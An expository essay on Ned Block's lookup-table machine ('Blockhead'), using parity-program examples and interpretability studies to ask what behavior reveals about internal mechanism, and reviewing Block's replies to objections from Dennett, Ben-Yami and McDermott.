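# Lookup tables, Blockhead and what behavior shows about internal structure

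## Behavior, mechanism and the inference from one to the other

A lookup table is a stored list that pairs each possible input with an output, so answering means finding the entry. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply. He used it to argue that a system could behave just as an intelligent being would and have no intelligence at all. Later writers nicknamed the machine Blockhead. The example also casts doubt on any inference from what a person, an animal or a neural network does to how it does it.

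A much smaller example has the same structure. Two programs read a 20-bit string and report its parity, meaning whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. The first looks up the answer in a table with one row for each of the 1,048,576 possible strings. The second reads the string from left to right and keeps a single bit, which starts at 0 and flips at each 1, so a final value of 1 means odd. A tester who tries every 20-bit string will find no disagreement, but if the tester enters a 21-bit string, the second program will still report its parity, while the first will have no row for it.

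The first program's behavior at that point depends on how its programmer handled missing rows. If it drops everything after the twentieth bit, it will be right on every 21-bit string that ends in 0 and wrong on every one that ends in 1. To fix this, the programmer has to add 2,097,152 rows, and each further bit of length requires twice as many new rows as the one before, while the second program needs no changes.

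Both are programs, meaning finite instructions and any data they store. The bit that the second program keeps is an internal state, a part of the machine that changes as input comes in and affects what the machine does next. The first program memorizes, which means it stores answers to particular inputs, and those answers don't help with other inputs. The second program generalizes to strings of any length, where generalizing means answering correctly on inputs that were not stored or trained on.

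Real programs are rarely pure lookup tables or pure rules. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses multiplication as an example. A table of single-digit products has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits. A table for all pairs of numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries and takes about 70,000 bits at the paper's rate of 7 bits an entry, which understates the larger table's size, since 99 × 99 alone needs 14. The method that children learn at school contains the smaller table and adds roughly 100 bits of rules for splitting numbers into digits and carrying. It takes about 800 bits in total and covers all 10,000 products and every longer one. *ruling out lookup tables*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sensibly counts a program as a whole as a lookup table if one can point to the entry for each particular input and its output. A program that first reduces a number to its last digit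 and then looks up the square of that digit does not qualify, because the first step already captures something about the function.

In machine learning, a world model is usually an internal model that predicts how an environment will change and how an agent's actions will change it, which is how the survey *World Models* (2026) defines it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require less in one respect, since the network need only represent the current state of the world in a form that some simple function can read out. They also refuse to infer a world model from accuracy. They note that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say it had a model of the game. This section uses only what the two definitions share, which is that a world model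 consists of internal states that stand for the states of some domain and that the system uses to work out what follows from what in that domain. The single bit in the parity program is about the smallest thing that could count as one.

### Three grades of behavioral equivalence

Two systems are behaviorally equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, but the term means little without a specified set of inputs.

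The weakest grade is agreement on a tested sample. People who study an AI system from outside nearly always have only this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, defines the behavioral approach as the study of input-output pairs from a finite test set. A test of the parity programs on a thousand random 20-bit strings covers less than 0.1% of the possible inputs, and a table with only those thousand rows would pass it.

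The next grade is agreement on all inputs up to some length. A tester can establish this by brute force for 20-bit inputs but not for an hour of typed English, so in arguments about conversation philosophers have to stipulate it (Block's machine has it by construction). Even when it holds, it does not determine the mechanism. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) notes that infinitely many algorithms agree with any given algorithm over a finite set of inputs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) gives a toy example close to the parity case, with three devices that produce the same outputs: a loop that updates two stored bits, an unrolled version that does the same work in a fixed chain of stages, and a table with an entry for every input history. The unrolled device handles inputs only up to a fixed length, as the table does, but it computes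 its answers step by step, so "table or rule" is not a complete list of the options.

The strongest grade is agreement on all inputs of every length. No finite table can match the parity rule at this grade, because it has only finitely many rows. No finite set of tests can establish the grade either without further assumptions. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has N inputs, a machine may match the specification for the first N and do something else afterwards. Engineers get round this by assuming a limit on how many internal states the machine has. A finite test suite can then be complete, although its size grows exponentially with the number of extra states allowed.

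Agreement at every length would not settle how a system works either. A third parity program could count the ones and check at the end whether the total is even. It would agree with the bit-flipper on every input. *Behavior versus structure*, a web page on the theory of agents, makes the same point with quicksort and bubblesort, which produce the same ordered list from any given list but use quite different steps.

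Much of the dispute about lookup tables is about whether a speaker means behavior on a sample of inputs, on all inputs up to a fixed length, or on inputs of every length. A finite table could reproduce the behavior on any sample and, in principle, on all inputs up to any fixed length, but not on inputs of every length. People who say that good behavior proves understanding have usually seen only a sample but reason as if they had seen the rest.

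An observer who can look inside a system can learn much more about its mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents two small noisy systems: a network of four parity units with loops, and a chain without loops. Their outputs have exactly the same probabilities two steps after the input arrives. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay learns nothing about which system they are testing, however many trials they run. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which system it is in about 17 trials.

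### The Turing test, behaviorism and functionalism

Block's argument is about intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine in another room and has to say which is which. He took a machine's success in this game as good grounds for attributing intelligence to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* records that the name "Turing Test" is also used for a stronger claim, that the right behavior is logically sufficient for having a mind. Blockhead threatens this stronger claim, which covers the machine's responses to anything the interrogator might have typed, whereas the game tests only a sample of conversation.

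The stronger claim rests on behaviorism about intelligence, the view that being intelligent consists in what a system does or would do, whatever goes on inside it. This view is related to what the encyclopedia's *Behaviorism* calls analytical behaviorism, which holds that attributing a belief to someone describes what that person might do in various situations and implies nothing about a particular internal state. On such a view, two systems that would respond the same way to every input cannot differ in intelligence.

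Functionalism holds that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal relations to sensory inputs, other mental states and behavior. The encyclopedia's *Functionalism* (2004) sets out an early version that describes a mind by a "machine table". Each line of the table gives the next state and the output for one combination of current state and input. The bit-flipping program needs four such lines, one for each pairing of "odd so far" or "even so far" with a 0 or a 1. A machine table differs from a lookup table of whole inputs because the same four lines work for strings of any length. Functionalists, unlike behaviorists, can therefore say that two systems with identical behavior differ in mind because their internal states play different roles.

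### How training leaves the mechanism open

Anyone who reads the code of the two parity programs can tell which uses a table and which uses a rule. This doesn't work for a neural network, because nobody writes the table or the rule into it. A network is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units, and numbers called weights fix how strongly each unit affects others. Training starts from random weights. The network computes an output for an example, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the right answer. Calculus then shows which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and the training program moves each weight slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with more examples. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the right answer is the next word or piece of a word. The usual loss depends only on outputs, so weights that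 store the training answers and weights that carry out a rule score equally well if they give the same outputs on the training examples. The finished network is a long list of numbers. Each answer depends on many weights that also affect many other answers, so even a network that has in effect memorized everything has no separate row for each answer.

The November 2026 experiments of He and colleagues include a case very similar to the parity example. They trained 30 networks, each with six hidden units, to report the running parity of six-bit strings, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. There are only 64 such strings, so a 64-row lookup table would have scored the same. The researchers then let a network read three bits, replaced the activity of some of its units with the activity that three other bits would have produced, let it read the remaining three, and checked whether the final output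 was correct for the substituted opening. The smallest group of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Since a few units can carry the parity forward to any ending, the results fit a network that stores a running parity bit better than one that stores a separate row for each string, at least for strings of this length. The accuracy figure alone could not have shown this, or that the networks differ.

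### What knowledge of the mechanism buys

When a program retrieves a correct answer from storage, that is no reason to expect a correct answer to the next question, unless that answer is stored too. Someone who knows that a program flips a bit at every 1 can predict what it will report about a string of a million bits without running it. Someone who knows that the program is a table can expect errors starting at bit 21. Someone who has the test results but doesn't know which program produced them would have difficulty predicting how it will handle longer strings.

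People who deploy AI systems are in roughly this position. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) reproduced the problem on a small scale in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained hundreds of small Transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on artificial tasks where several rules give perfect scores on data like the training data. On a new kind of data, the networks followed different rules. The researchers could predict which rule a network would follow using only its attention patterns on familiar data, which show which parts of the input it draws on.

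When the researchers in that study disabled the patterns that predicted the rule, some turned out to have been suppressing it, so an internal feature can predict a behavior without being the mechanism that produces it. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) found across five tasks that features which cause a model's answers predict its correctness more robustly than features which don't, especially when the inputs shift. Causal features therefore seem to be the safer guide, though other features can also work. Prediction is still not routine, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting generalization failures as a significant challenge. Even a known mechanism supports a prediction only if the network keeps using it when the input changes.

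In the discussion under *ruling out lookup tables*, one commenter questioned whether the distinction between tables and algorithms is useful. The commenter argued that a black box can be tested very broadly, that nearly all real programs mix tables with algorithms, and that for prediction, knowing which algorithm a program uses almost always matters more than knowing whether it uses a table or an algorithm. The last point is right, and the 30 parity networks support it. The first is weaker, because broad testing helps only to the extent that the tests resemble later inputs, and for a system that accepts ordinary text, the untested inputs will always vastly outnumber the tested ones.

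Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of an agent (*Agent structure problem*). The word "probably" is meant to allow for lookup tables, the standard counterexample. Whether that qualification is enough depends on what else one knows about the system, starting with its size.

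## Block's thought experiment and his replies to objections

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described such a table before Block did, in the opening pages of *Automata Studies* (1956), a volume they edited. They took Turing to be defining thinking by his game and pointed out a disadvantage of the definition. An engineer could in principle build a machine with arbitrarily chosen responses to every possible input. It would look up each response in a "dictionary", using the past history as well as the latest input. With a suitable dictionary, the machine would satisfy the definition but would not fit "our usual intuitive concept of thinking". Jack Copeland quotes the passage in his 2004 introduction to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He adds that several philosophers rediscovered the objection and that Block usually gets the credit.

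Block's *Troubles with Functionalism*, first published in 1978, included a sketch of the machine, though the article's target was functionalism. Its best-known example is a robot whose head contains a crowd of little men, each of whom carries out one line of a person's machine table. That robot shares the person's functional organization, so a functionalist has to grant it the person's mental states. A lookup table shares only the person's outputs. The full argument followed in 1981, and Stephen White arrived at the same machine independently in 1982. Frank Jackson called it "Blockhead" in 1993, according to a footnote by Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. The name stuck, and Block's list of publications includes a 2019 volume of essays on his work called *Blockheads!*

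### The behaviorist account that Block attacks

Block's 1981 paper defends psychologism, the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Shannon and McCarthy had made their case in a paragraph, but Block takes much longer, partly because he first states the opposing view as strongly as he can.

The crudest form defines intelligence as passing the Turing test. This makes the test right by definition, even if a machine passes by luck or fails for an irrelevant reason. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass fixes this but still depends on a human judge, who might mark down an intelligent machine for its machine-like style. Judges can also be gullible. ELIZA, a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that is about 200 lines long in one version, imitates a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If someone types that their father is afraid of everybody,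 it finds "father", which ranks above "everybody" on its list, and asks what else comes to mind about the father. At a restricted Turing test in Boston in 1991, where Block was a referee, five of ten judges took a variant of ELIZA for a human.

Block therefore drops the judge. He concedes, for the sake of argument, that a behaviorist can say what makes a reply "sensible" without using mental terms, though he doubts that anyone can. Intelligence then becomes a disposition to reply sensibly to whatever an interrogator might type.

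Philosophers already had three standard objections to definitions of this kind:

- Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had pointed out that what a mental state leads someone to do depends on their other mental states. A person who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if they know what it is and don't suspect a joke involving axle grease.
- Hilary Putnam had imagined perfect actors who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. One can equally imagine actors who show all the signs of pain and feel none.
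- People with paralysis, and imaginary brains kept alive in vats, can be in pain without any disposition to move or cry out.

Applied to intelligence, these objections show that a disposition to act intelligently is not necessary for being intelligent, because an intelligent machine might believe it was better off acting stupid. But they don't show that the disposition is insufficient, because it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

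Block replaces dispositions with capacities to meet the objections on the first count too. A disposition is, roughly, a set of conditionals of the form "if input *i* occurs, output *o* follows". A capacity adds an internal state to the condition, giving the form "if the system is in state *s* and input *i* occurs, output *o* follows". A paralyzed person, or someone determined to seem stupid, lacks the disposition to reply sensibly but has the capacity, because they would reply sensibly with working nerves or a different motive. Block calls the resulting view the neo-Turing Test conception. It defines intelligence, or more precisely conversational intelligence, as "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of verbal stimuli, "whatever they may be".

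A strict behaviorist may feel that any mention of internal states concedes too much. Block doesn't mind the concession, since he wants to show that the account fails even when it can refer to internal states. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) makes the related point that a tester who sees only a sample of behavior seems to need a theory of how the agent works before concluding that it has a capacity.

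### The list and the tree

For a test that lasts an hour, Block calls a string of sentences typable if a human typist could type it in an hour or less. Typing speed is limited and keyboards have finitely many keys, so the number of typable strings is finite, though vast. A large and clever team of programmers picks out every typable string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party, say the second, makes sense throughout. Block calls these the sensible strings. The interrogator's side can be anything, even gibberish, so the list covers whatever an interrogator might type. A nonsensical reply counts as sensible if the interrogator asked for nonsense.

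The machine uses the list as follows:

1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C.
4. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.
5. The two continue in this way until the hour is up.

The machine may switch to a different string at every turn. The conversation stays coherent because every string it can pick matches everything typed so far and makes sense from the beginning. Block suggests that the programmers could make the replies convincing by writing them all as one particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to a teletype to answer silly questions.

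In the second version, the programmers store a tree. They write one reply to each possible opening remark. Under each reply they write down everything the interrogator could type next in the time left, write one reply to each of those remarks, and continue this way down the tree. The tree stores a shared opening once, whereas the list in the first version repeats it in every string that starts with it.

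Suppose an interrogator opens by asking "Do you like the seaside?" The machine finds that remark on the top level of its tree and types the stored reply, "I do, if somebody else carries the chairs." The interrogator then asks "Who carried them last time?" The machine finds this question among the remarks listed under its first reply and types the answer stored there, "My nephew, and he moaned all the way." The machine appears to remember the chairs because a programmer who could see the whole conversation wrote that answer for that position in the tree. The machine itself keeps track only of its position. If the interrogator had opened with "Who carried them last time?", the machine would have followed a different branch and might have typed "Carried what, dear?" Even a misspelling of "carried" leads to a separate branch, for which somebody had to write another reply.

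The tree-searcher's internal state is its position in the tree. No two conversations lead to the same position, so the tree-searcher is a pure case of memorization. The bit-flipping parity program, by contrast, ends on "odd" after 524,288 different 20-bit strings, and it processes any later input the same way whichever of those strings came before.

### From conversation to all behavior

A behaviorist could accept all this about typed conversation and still hold that intelligence consists in everything a creature does with its body and senses. Block replies that the programmers could make a table for a robot too, as long as the robot has a finite number of possible inputs over a finite time.

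Block gives two reasons to think that an intelligent being could meet this condition. The first is empirical. He imagines a surface over all the sense organs that rounds off every stimulus, so that 0.111… units becomes 0.11. Block claims that sufficiently fine rounding will make no difference to the brain or to behavior. The second reason, which he prefers to rely on, is conceptual. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and pass on grids of black and white dots. If they resembled people in every other way, nobody would call them unintelligent because of their eyes. A grid of 100 dots can show only 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures, so a film with a fixed number of frames can take only finitely many forms. Programmers could in principle catalogue every film and store a movement for each.

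The conceptual reason is enough to refute behaviorism as a general theory of intelligence, because it shows that a table could match the behavior of a possible intelligent being. Block also concludes that a robot could have every behavioral capacity that humans have. That claim depends on the empirical reason, which he mentions only briefly.

### The argument and how little it claims

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

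1. If the neo-Turing Test conception is true, then any possible system with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever an interrogator types is intelligent.
2. The string-searching machine is logically possible, and it would have that capacity.
3. The string-searching machine would not be intelligent.
4. Therefore the neo-Turing Test conception is false.

Block then argues for psychologism. The machine's actual and potential behavior is what one would expect of an intelligent being, so he reasons that the way it produces that behavior must disqualify it. He admits a small gap, since he has not shown that the machine would respond exactly as some real person would. He fills it by imagining that the programmers use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out what she would say.

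The argument depends most on the third premise, which critics such as Drew McDermott have since disputed. Block says the machine has the intelligence of a toaster or, in his later restatement, a jukebox. In his view it lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, which may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he cannot say much more. He doesn't think he has to, just as one could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better definition.

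Block concludes only that at least one kind of processing rules out intelligence, not that intelligence requires any particular kind. He imagines Martians who trade with people, contribute to their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists then discover that the two species draw inferences in quite different ways, as if one designer had applied rules directly to English sentences and another had first translated the sentences into a logical language. Psychologism does not require us to call the Martians unintelligent for that reason, which would be "crude human chauvinism".

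### Whose intelligence is it?

Block says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. One might object that the same is true of any intelligent machine that people build. He replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children do even though their parents helped develop it. The string-searcher is different because somebody thought of each reply in advance, so if it produces a good pun, the programmers can say which of them wrote it.

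Block compares the machine to a two-way radio with a clever person at the other end. Both pass on someone else's intelligence, but the person on the radio has to hear each question before answering, while the machine's programmers finished their work before the interrogator typed anything. The machine therefore has its own capacity to answer, which the radio lacks, so only the machine is a counterexample to the neo-Turing Test conception.

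Block's other comparison is with a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones plays Black against the first grandmaster and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, waits for the reply, and plays that reply on the first board. In effect, the grandmasters are playing each other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his intelligence, because he copies them and got the method from a comic book. The philosopher Georges Rey told Block the story was true.

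Block argues in his sixteenth footnote that a machine identical to his, but produced by cosmic accident with no programmers at all, would be just as unintelligent. In both cases the reason is that the machine's information processing is "of the most elementary sort", not that its replies came from other people, as the comparisons with Jones and the radio could suggest. Those stories explain how good performance can mislead an observer, while the case against the machine itself depends entirely on how simple its processing is.

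### Has Block changed the meaning of the word?

People normally judge intelligence by what someone says and does, so Block might seem to be adding a new condition about what goes on inside. He answers that the ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances, as the case of Jones shows. He also borrows a point from Putnam about words for natural kinds. Something can pass all the usual tests for being an X and still not be one, because its underlying nature differs from that of the things people have been calling X. Reporting such a discovery does not change the meaning of the word.

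Block also considers what would follow if people turned out to process information exactly as the machine does. He is unsure what he would say. On one theory of reference, "intelligence" applies to whatever humans do, so he would have to admit that the machine was intelligent. He compares this to asking an atheist "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can grant that God would then exist and still not believe that God exists. In a footnote, however, Block leans towards arguing that string-searching fails a minimal requirement for the word to apply. Either way, he thinks the evidence from cognitive psychology, though crude, is overwhelmingly against the idea that people search stored strings.

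### Tests without a fixed length

One objection is that the programmers have to know how long the test will last. A tester who chose the length at random, or set no limit, would eventually run past the end of any particular table. Block replies that few people could pass a Turing test that lasted ninety years and none could pass one that lasted five hundred, so intelligence cannot require a capacity to go on forever.

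A better version of the objection appeals to idealization. Linguists such as Noam Chomsky hold that people can understand sentences of any length, if one ignores boredom, limited memory and death. Under the same idealization, people could presumably pass a test of any length, but the string-searcher could not. Block "cheerfully" concedes that this is probably right. But he argues that a behaviorist is not entitled to the idealization, because stating it requires separating the mechanisms of thought from those of memory and motivation, and asking what the first would do with unlimited help from the others.

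Block also rejects an idealization that removes only death from natural causes. If people can't erase long-term memories, they might lose the ability to converse once their memories were full, though they would have been intelligent before that. And if human memory holds no more than two hundred years of talk, a machine whose strings looped back to their beginnings after a thousand years might do as well as a person indefinitely. He also describes a machine whose programmers keep extending the tapes during the conversation, without ever seeing what the interrogator types.

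These replies succeed against a behaviorist. But a fixed table can only handle conversations up to a certain length, a limit that an idealized person lacks. Anyone willing to talk about mechanisms can use that difference as evidence about which kind of system they are dealing with.

### Is logical possibility enough?

Block estimates that the list would need roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe, but he argues that the machine only has to be logically possible. Behaviorists generally meant their analyses as definitions of mental concepts, and a definition has to hold in every possible situation. If "intelligent" meant "able to reply sensibly", an unintelligent machine with that ability would be impossible even in a universe with different physics, just as a married bachelor would be.

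This reply depends on behaviorism being a claim about concepts, and Copeland defends Turing by arguing that he made no such claim. On his reading, Turing claimed only that whatever plays the imitation game satisfactorily does in fact think, and a machine that could exist only in a very different world is no counterexample to that. In a 1952 discussion, Turing said that he was not trying to define thinking. When the mathematician Max Newman objected that a computer would take thousands of millions of years to find the best chess move by brute force, Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty. Copeland is probably right about Turing, but Block still has a good argument against anyone who does define thinking by behavior.

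Block also replies to someone who treats the neo-Turing Test conception as a scientific claim. He first asks what research it has helped, and mentions behaviorist psychology as a discouraging example. He then supposes that the conception is a law of human psychology. In a world where matter was infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a head, while people's psychology stayed as it is. A machine there could converse sensibly without being intelligent, so no psychological law could make the two the same thing. His best reply of this kind is in a footnote. He supposes that intelligence and the capacity for sensible conversation always go together, and that scientists can explain this by showing that a certain cognitive structure produces the capacity. In that case, he argues, intelligence should be identified with the structure.

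Block also suggests ways to shrink the machine. The test could use Basic English, which has 850 words, and the programmers could use the tree version of the machine. A machine that only had to do as well as most people, who get bored and misread questions, might manage with fewer branches and some of ELIZA's tricks. He accepts that these changes only postpone the explosion in size.

Block's appeal to logical possibility has no force against someone who regards good conversation merely as strong evidence of intelligence in the actual world. Such a person can discount the table because of its size. The same objection applies to Block's example of an endlessly growing tape, at least where he relies on its being logically possible. His points about Jones and about the vocabulary of idealization don't depend on whether behaviorism is a claim about concepts.

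### Dennett's amendment

The philosopher Daniel Dennett responded to an early version of the paper at a conference in Cincinnati in 1978. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly while avoiding an exponential explosion of search. In such an explosion, each extra step in a task multiplies the resources needed. If each step multiplies them by ten, a task with three extra steps requires a thousand times as much. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had described averting this explosion as the task of intelligence.

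Block's main reply is that Dennett has conceded psychologism, because a rule about how a system may arrive at its answers is a condition on internal processing, even if a minimal one. This seems right whether the amended account is a definition or a scientific hypothesis.

Block also argues that the amendment is ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine may qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since human thinking may also succeed only by postponing it. The first half of this dilemma is weaker because it requires a table that someone could actually store. Shieber also points out that the size of Block's machine grows exponentially, but its search time does not. He therefore takes the useful amendment to be a limit on storage, which amounts to a ban on memorization.

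### Machines that simulate a person

Block's last complaint about the amendment is that it was made to exclude one example, and others might get past it. He describes a computer that starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in someone's body. It calculates how the particles move when light from the teletype reaches the person's eyes, and so works out what the fingers will type. The machine stores no conversations and solves the same equations repeatedly, so if it can run for an hour, it may be able to run for a decade with the same equipment. A second machine does this with the states of the person's neurons, and a third with the states of their psychological mechanisms, using some adequate theory from the distant future.

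Block says that all three are "arguably" unintelligent. He argues this only for the psychological simulator, and only in outline. Suppose someone asks you to name your favorite philosopher, and you think for a moment and answer "Heraclitus". Your robot double turns the question into a description of its sound, and a computer works out from a description of your mind that you would make the noise "Heraclitus". Block then replaces the computer with a tiny person who reads only Chinese and follows a Chinese manual about you. This person understands neither the question nor the answer. Block asks why anyone should think that the robot with the computer has thoughts of its own.

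This is much less convincing than the case against the table. The psychological simulator tracks states that correspond to the person's own and works out each one from the last, so nobody can dismiss it for processing "of the most elementary sort". Block warns in a footnote that intuitions about such creatures are easy to manipulate, and he allows that some systems with little people inside are intelligent. Shieber finds the claim hard to distinguish in spirit from the philosopher John Searle's view that no system could think merely by manipulating symbols, which Block had opposed. Shieber reports in a footnote that Block told him in 2002 the passage goes too far, although its hedges may make it literally true.

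The retreat leaves the argument from the table intact, but it weakens Block's reason for doubting that unintelligent systems which pass the Turing test share any interesting kind of processing. He had based that doubt on the simulators. Without them, the obvious candidate for a shared kind of processing is very simple processes that operate over enormous memories, which he had mentioned just before.

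## Disputes over whether the table is mindless and where it came from

Block's argument depends on readers agreeing that the machine has no intelligence and that its simple processing is the reason, and most do. McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, thought that nearly everyone who hears the argument accepts it, and that very few have asked how intelligent such a program would be if it existed. Some critics accept the table for the sake of argument but dispute either that it lacks intelligence or that its simple processing is the reason.

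### Does the fault lie in what the machine does?

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine can answer questions as an intelligent person would but lacks intelligence. He attributes this lack to the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal processes, so he thinks the example supports a form of behaviorism. He sides with Wittgenstein, who held that, for the purposes of psychology, there might be chaos inside a speaker.

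This position requires some difference in behavior that is compatible with an hour of sensible typing. There are several candidates, but Block can deal with most of them by adding rows to the table.

The most obvious objection is that a table finished last year contains no sensible reply about this morning's events. Block answers that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years, or could update the table periodically, which would be much harder. The first answer is good, because missing the news doesn't make a person less intelligent.

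Timing is harder for a lookup table to fake. In McDermott (2013), *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, a judge asks Aunt Bertha for 347 + 702 and then for 40803 divided by 203. She ought to take longer over the division, so the table has to store a delay for every character it types. A judge could also type "Mary had a little lamb" twice, once slowly and once quickly, and ask which was which. The table would need separate entries for every typing rhythm. McDermott avoids this by having the judge's text arrive all at once. Block could instead include the rhythms in the table, since his thought experiment doesn't limit storage.

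Repetition might also reveal the machine. If the tree holds one reply to each remark, two judges who type the same things will get the same conversation, so McDermott says the judges must not compare notes. But the conversations match only because somebody resets the machine between interviews. Any deterministic program, even one that reasoned, would repeat itself if it were reset and given the same remarks.

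A typing machine also differs from a person in that it can only produce words, while someone who complains about carrying chairs to the beach can usually carry one. This seems the most promising difference for a follower of Wittgenstein to cite, and Block answers it with a table-driven robot. McDermott doubts that anyone has specified that robot well enough to imagine it. A jet passing overhead might call for a comment, so the programmers would have to anticipate the jet, and perhaps the position and momentum of every atom within a light-hour. That is a problem for anyone who wants to picture the table, but it doesn't give a behaviorist any particular act that the robot would get wrong.

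So Block can account for any difference that would show up in outputs within a fixed period. Ben-Yami's position would be safer if "linguistic behavior" also covered how a speaker came to have the replies, because reciting answers that others wrote is different from answering, even if the words are the same. But that difference is in where the words came from, and Block had already written that intelligent behavior needs a "partly etiological" notion, meaning one that takes causes into account.

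### Who may build the table

In his detailed argument about causes, McDermott sets three ground rules for the thought experiment. The first two are that the table must be exhaustive, with no shortcuts, and that nobody may have built it by acting out the conversations.

His argument for the second rule starts with an actor who improvises as Aunt Bertha. If the actor fools the judge, no machine has passed the test. McDermott then replaces the actor with a troupe, one member for each remark the judge might make next. Each member records a reply in advance, the machine plays the recording that fits, and the troupe starts on replies to the following remark. The judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. The troupe could work two remarks ahead, then three, and so on until it has recorded the entire tree before the conversation starts. McDermott finds no credible boundary in this series,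 so if the first arrangement is cheating, the last one is too. He quotes the philosopher Richard Purtill, who argued similarly in 1971 that if a programmer wrote the machine's answers, the interrogator is only comparing two sets of human answers.

Block's comparison with a two-way radio gives him a partial reply, because the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the questions. In a conversation of fifty exchanges, a troupe that works three remarks ahead still has to hear forty-seven of the questions, and one that works forty-nine ahead has to hear one. A troupe that finishes the tree hears none, so the actors could all be dead by the time the test begins and the machine would still answer. This difference from the radio is small, but it supports Block's claim that the machine has a capacity of its own. It doesn't show that the wit in the replies belongs to anyone except the actors,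 which Block never claimed.

The rule supports Block's argument. It excludes a table because of its history, so a judge who has only the transcript cannot apply it. If a good performance counts as evidence of intelligence only when nobody scripted it, then the performance alone isn't enough to show intelligence. McDermott can accept this because he says he isn't defending the Turing test, but a behaviorist can't.

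### Turning a mind into a table

McDermott has ruled out the actors, so he needs another way for the table to be made, and his third rule provides one. Under this rule, we must leave open the possibility that some computer program correctly models a person's beliefs, wishes and reasoning, whatever turns out to be true of conscious experience. He argues that much of cognitive science works on this assumption, and that it is hard to see how psychology could be scientific if no model of a brain could ever be good enough. He adds that anyone who rejects the rule already thinks no program can be intelligent, and so doesn't need an argument about tables.

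Suppose, then, that there is such a model of Aunt Bertha. It has a knowledge base, a store of what she believes, which includes the fact that her husband is called Herb. The program runs in a loop. It reads a remark, works out a reply with the help of the knowledge base, updates the knowledge base and waits for the next remark. Because the test lasts an hour, McDermott can rewrite the program in steps, none of which changes what it would type:

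1. Add a counter that holds the most time that could be left, and stop the program when it reaches zero.
2. Write out the first pass through the loop as separate code. Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, make a similar change called loop unrolling to gain speed.
3. After the instruction that reads the judge's remark, add a branch for every remark the judge could type, and copy the rest of the program into each branch.
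4. Within a branch, the remark and the knowledge base are both fixed. Work out Bertha's reaction now, replace the code for reacting with an instruction to print the reply, and keep the updated knowledge base for the next round. If the code calls for a random number, draw it now.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 inside every branch until the counter has run out everywhere.
6. Flatten the nested branches into a single list. Each line of the list checks for one complete sequence of remarks and prints one reply.

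The result is a lookup table, or close enough to one that the difference doesn't matter. A mechanical procedure did all the rewriting, without any programmer imagining a conversation.

The bit-flipping parity program is small enough to rewrite the same way for two-bit strings. The first round of rewriting produces two branches, one with the stored bit fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1. The second round produces four branches, in which 00 gives even, 01 gives odd, 10 gives odd and 11 gives even. The resulting table contains neither the stored bit nor the instruction to flip it. The original program reached the same internal state after 01 as after 10, whereas the table has two unconnected rows that happen to contain the same word.

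McDermott treats Bertha's knowledge base the same way. The name "Herb" appears in every branch where the judge asks her husband's name. If a judge says his name is Pradeep and later asks whether she remembers it, the reply stored on that branch includes "Pradeep". Once the printed replies cover every way a belief could affect what Bertha types, McDermott discards the knowledge base. He calls the outcome "behaviorist heaven", since any fact about what the program believes has become an enormous but finite list of things it would type.

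McDermott then asks at what point in the series the program stops being intelligent. Its abilities never change. If the original Bertha had a doctorate in mathematics, every later version is just as good at mathematics for the hour. He sees no plausible point at which the mental states could disappear. He concludes that if the model has them, the table does too, and that nobody can dismiss the table's intelligence without argument.

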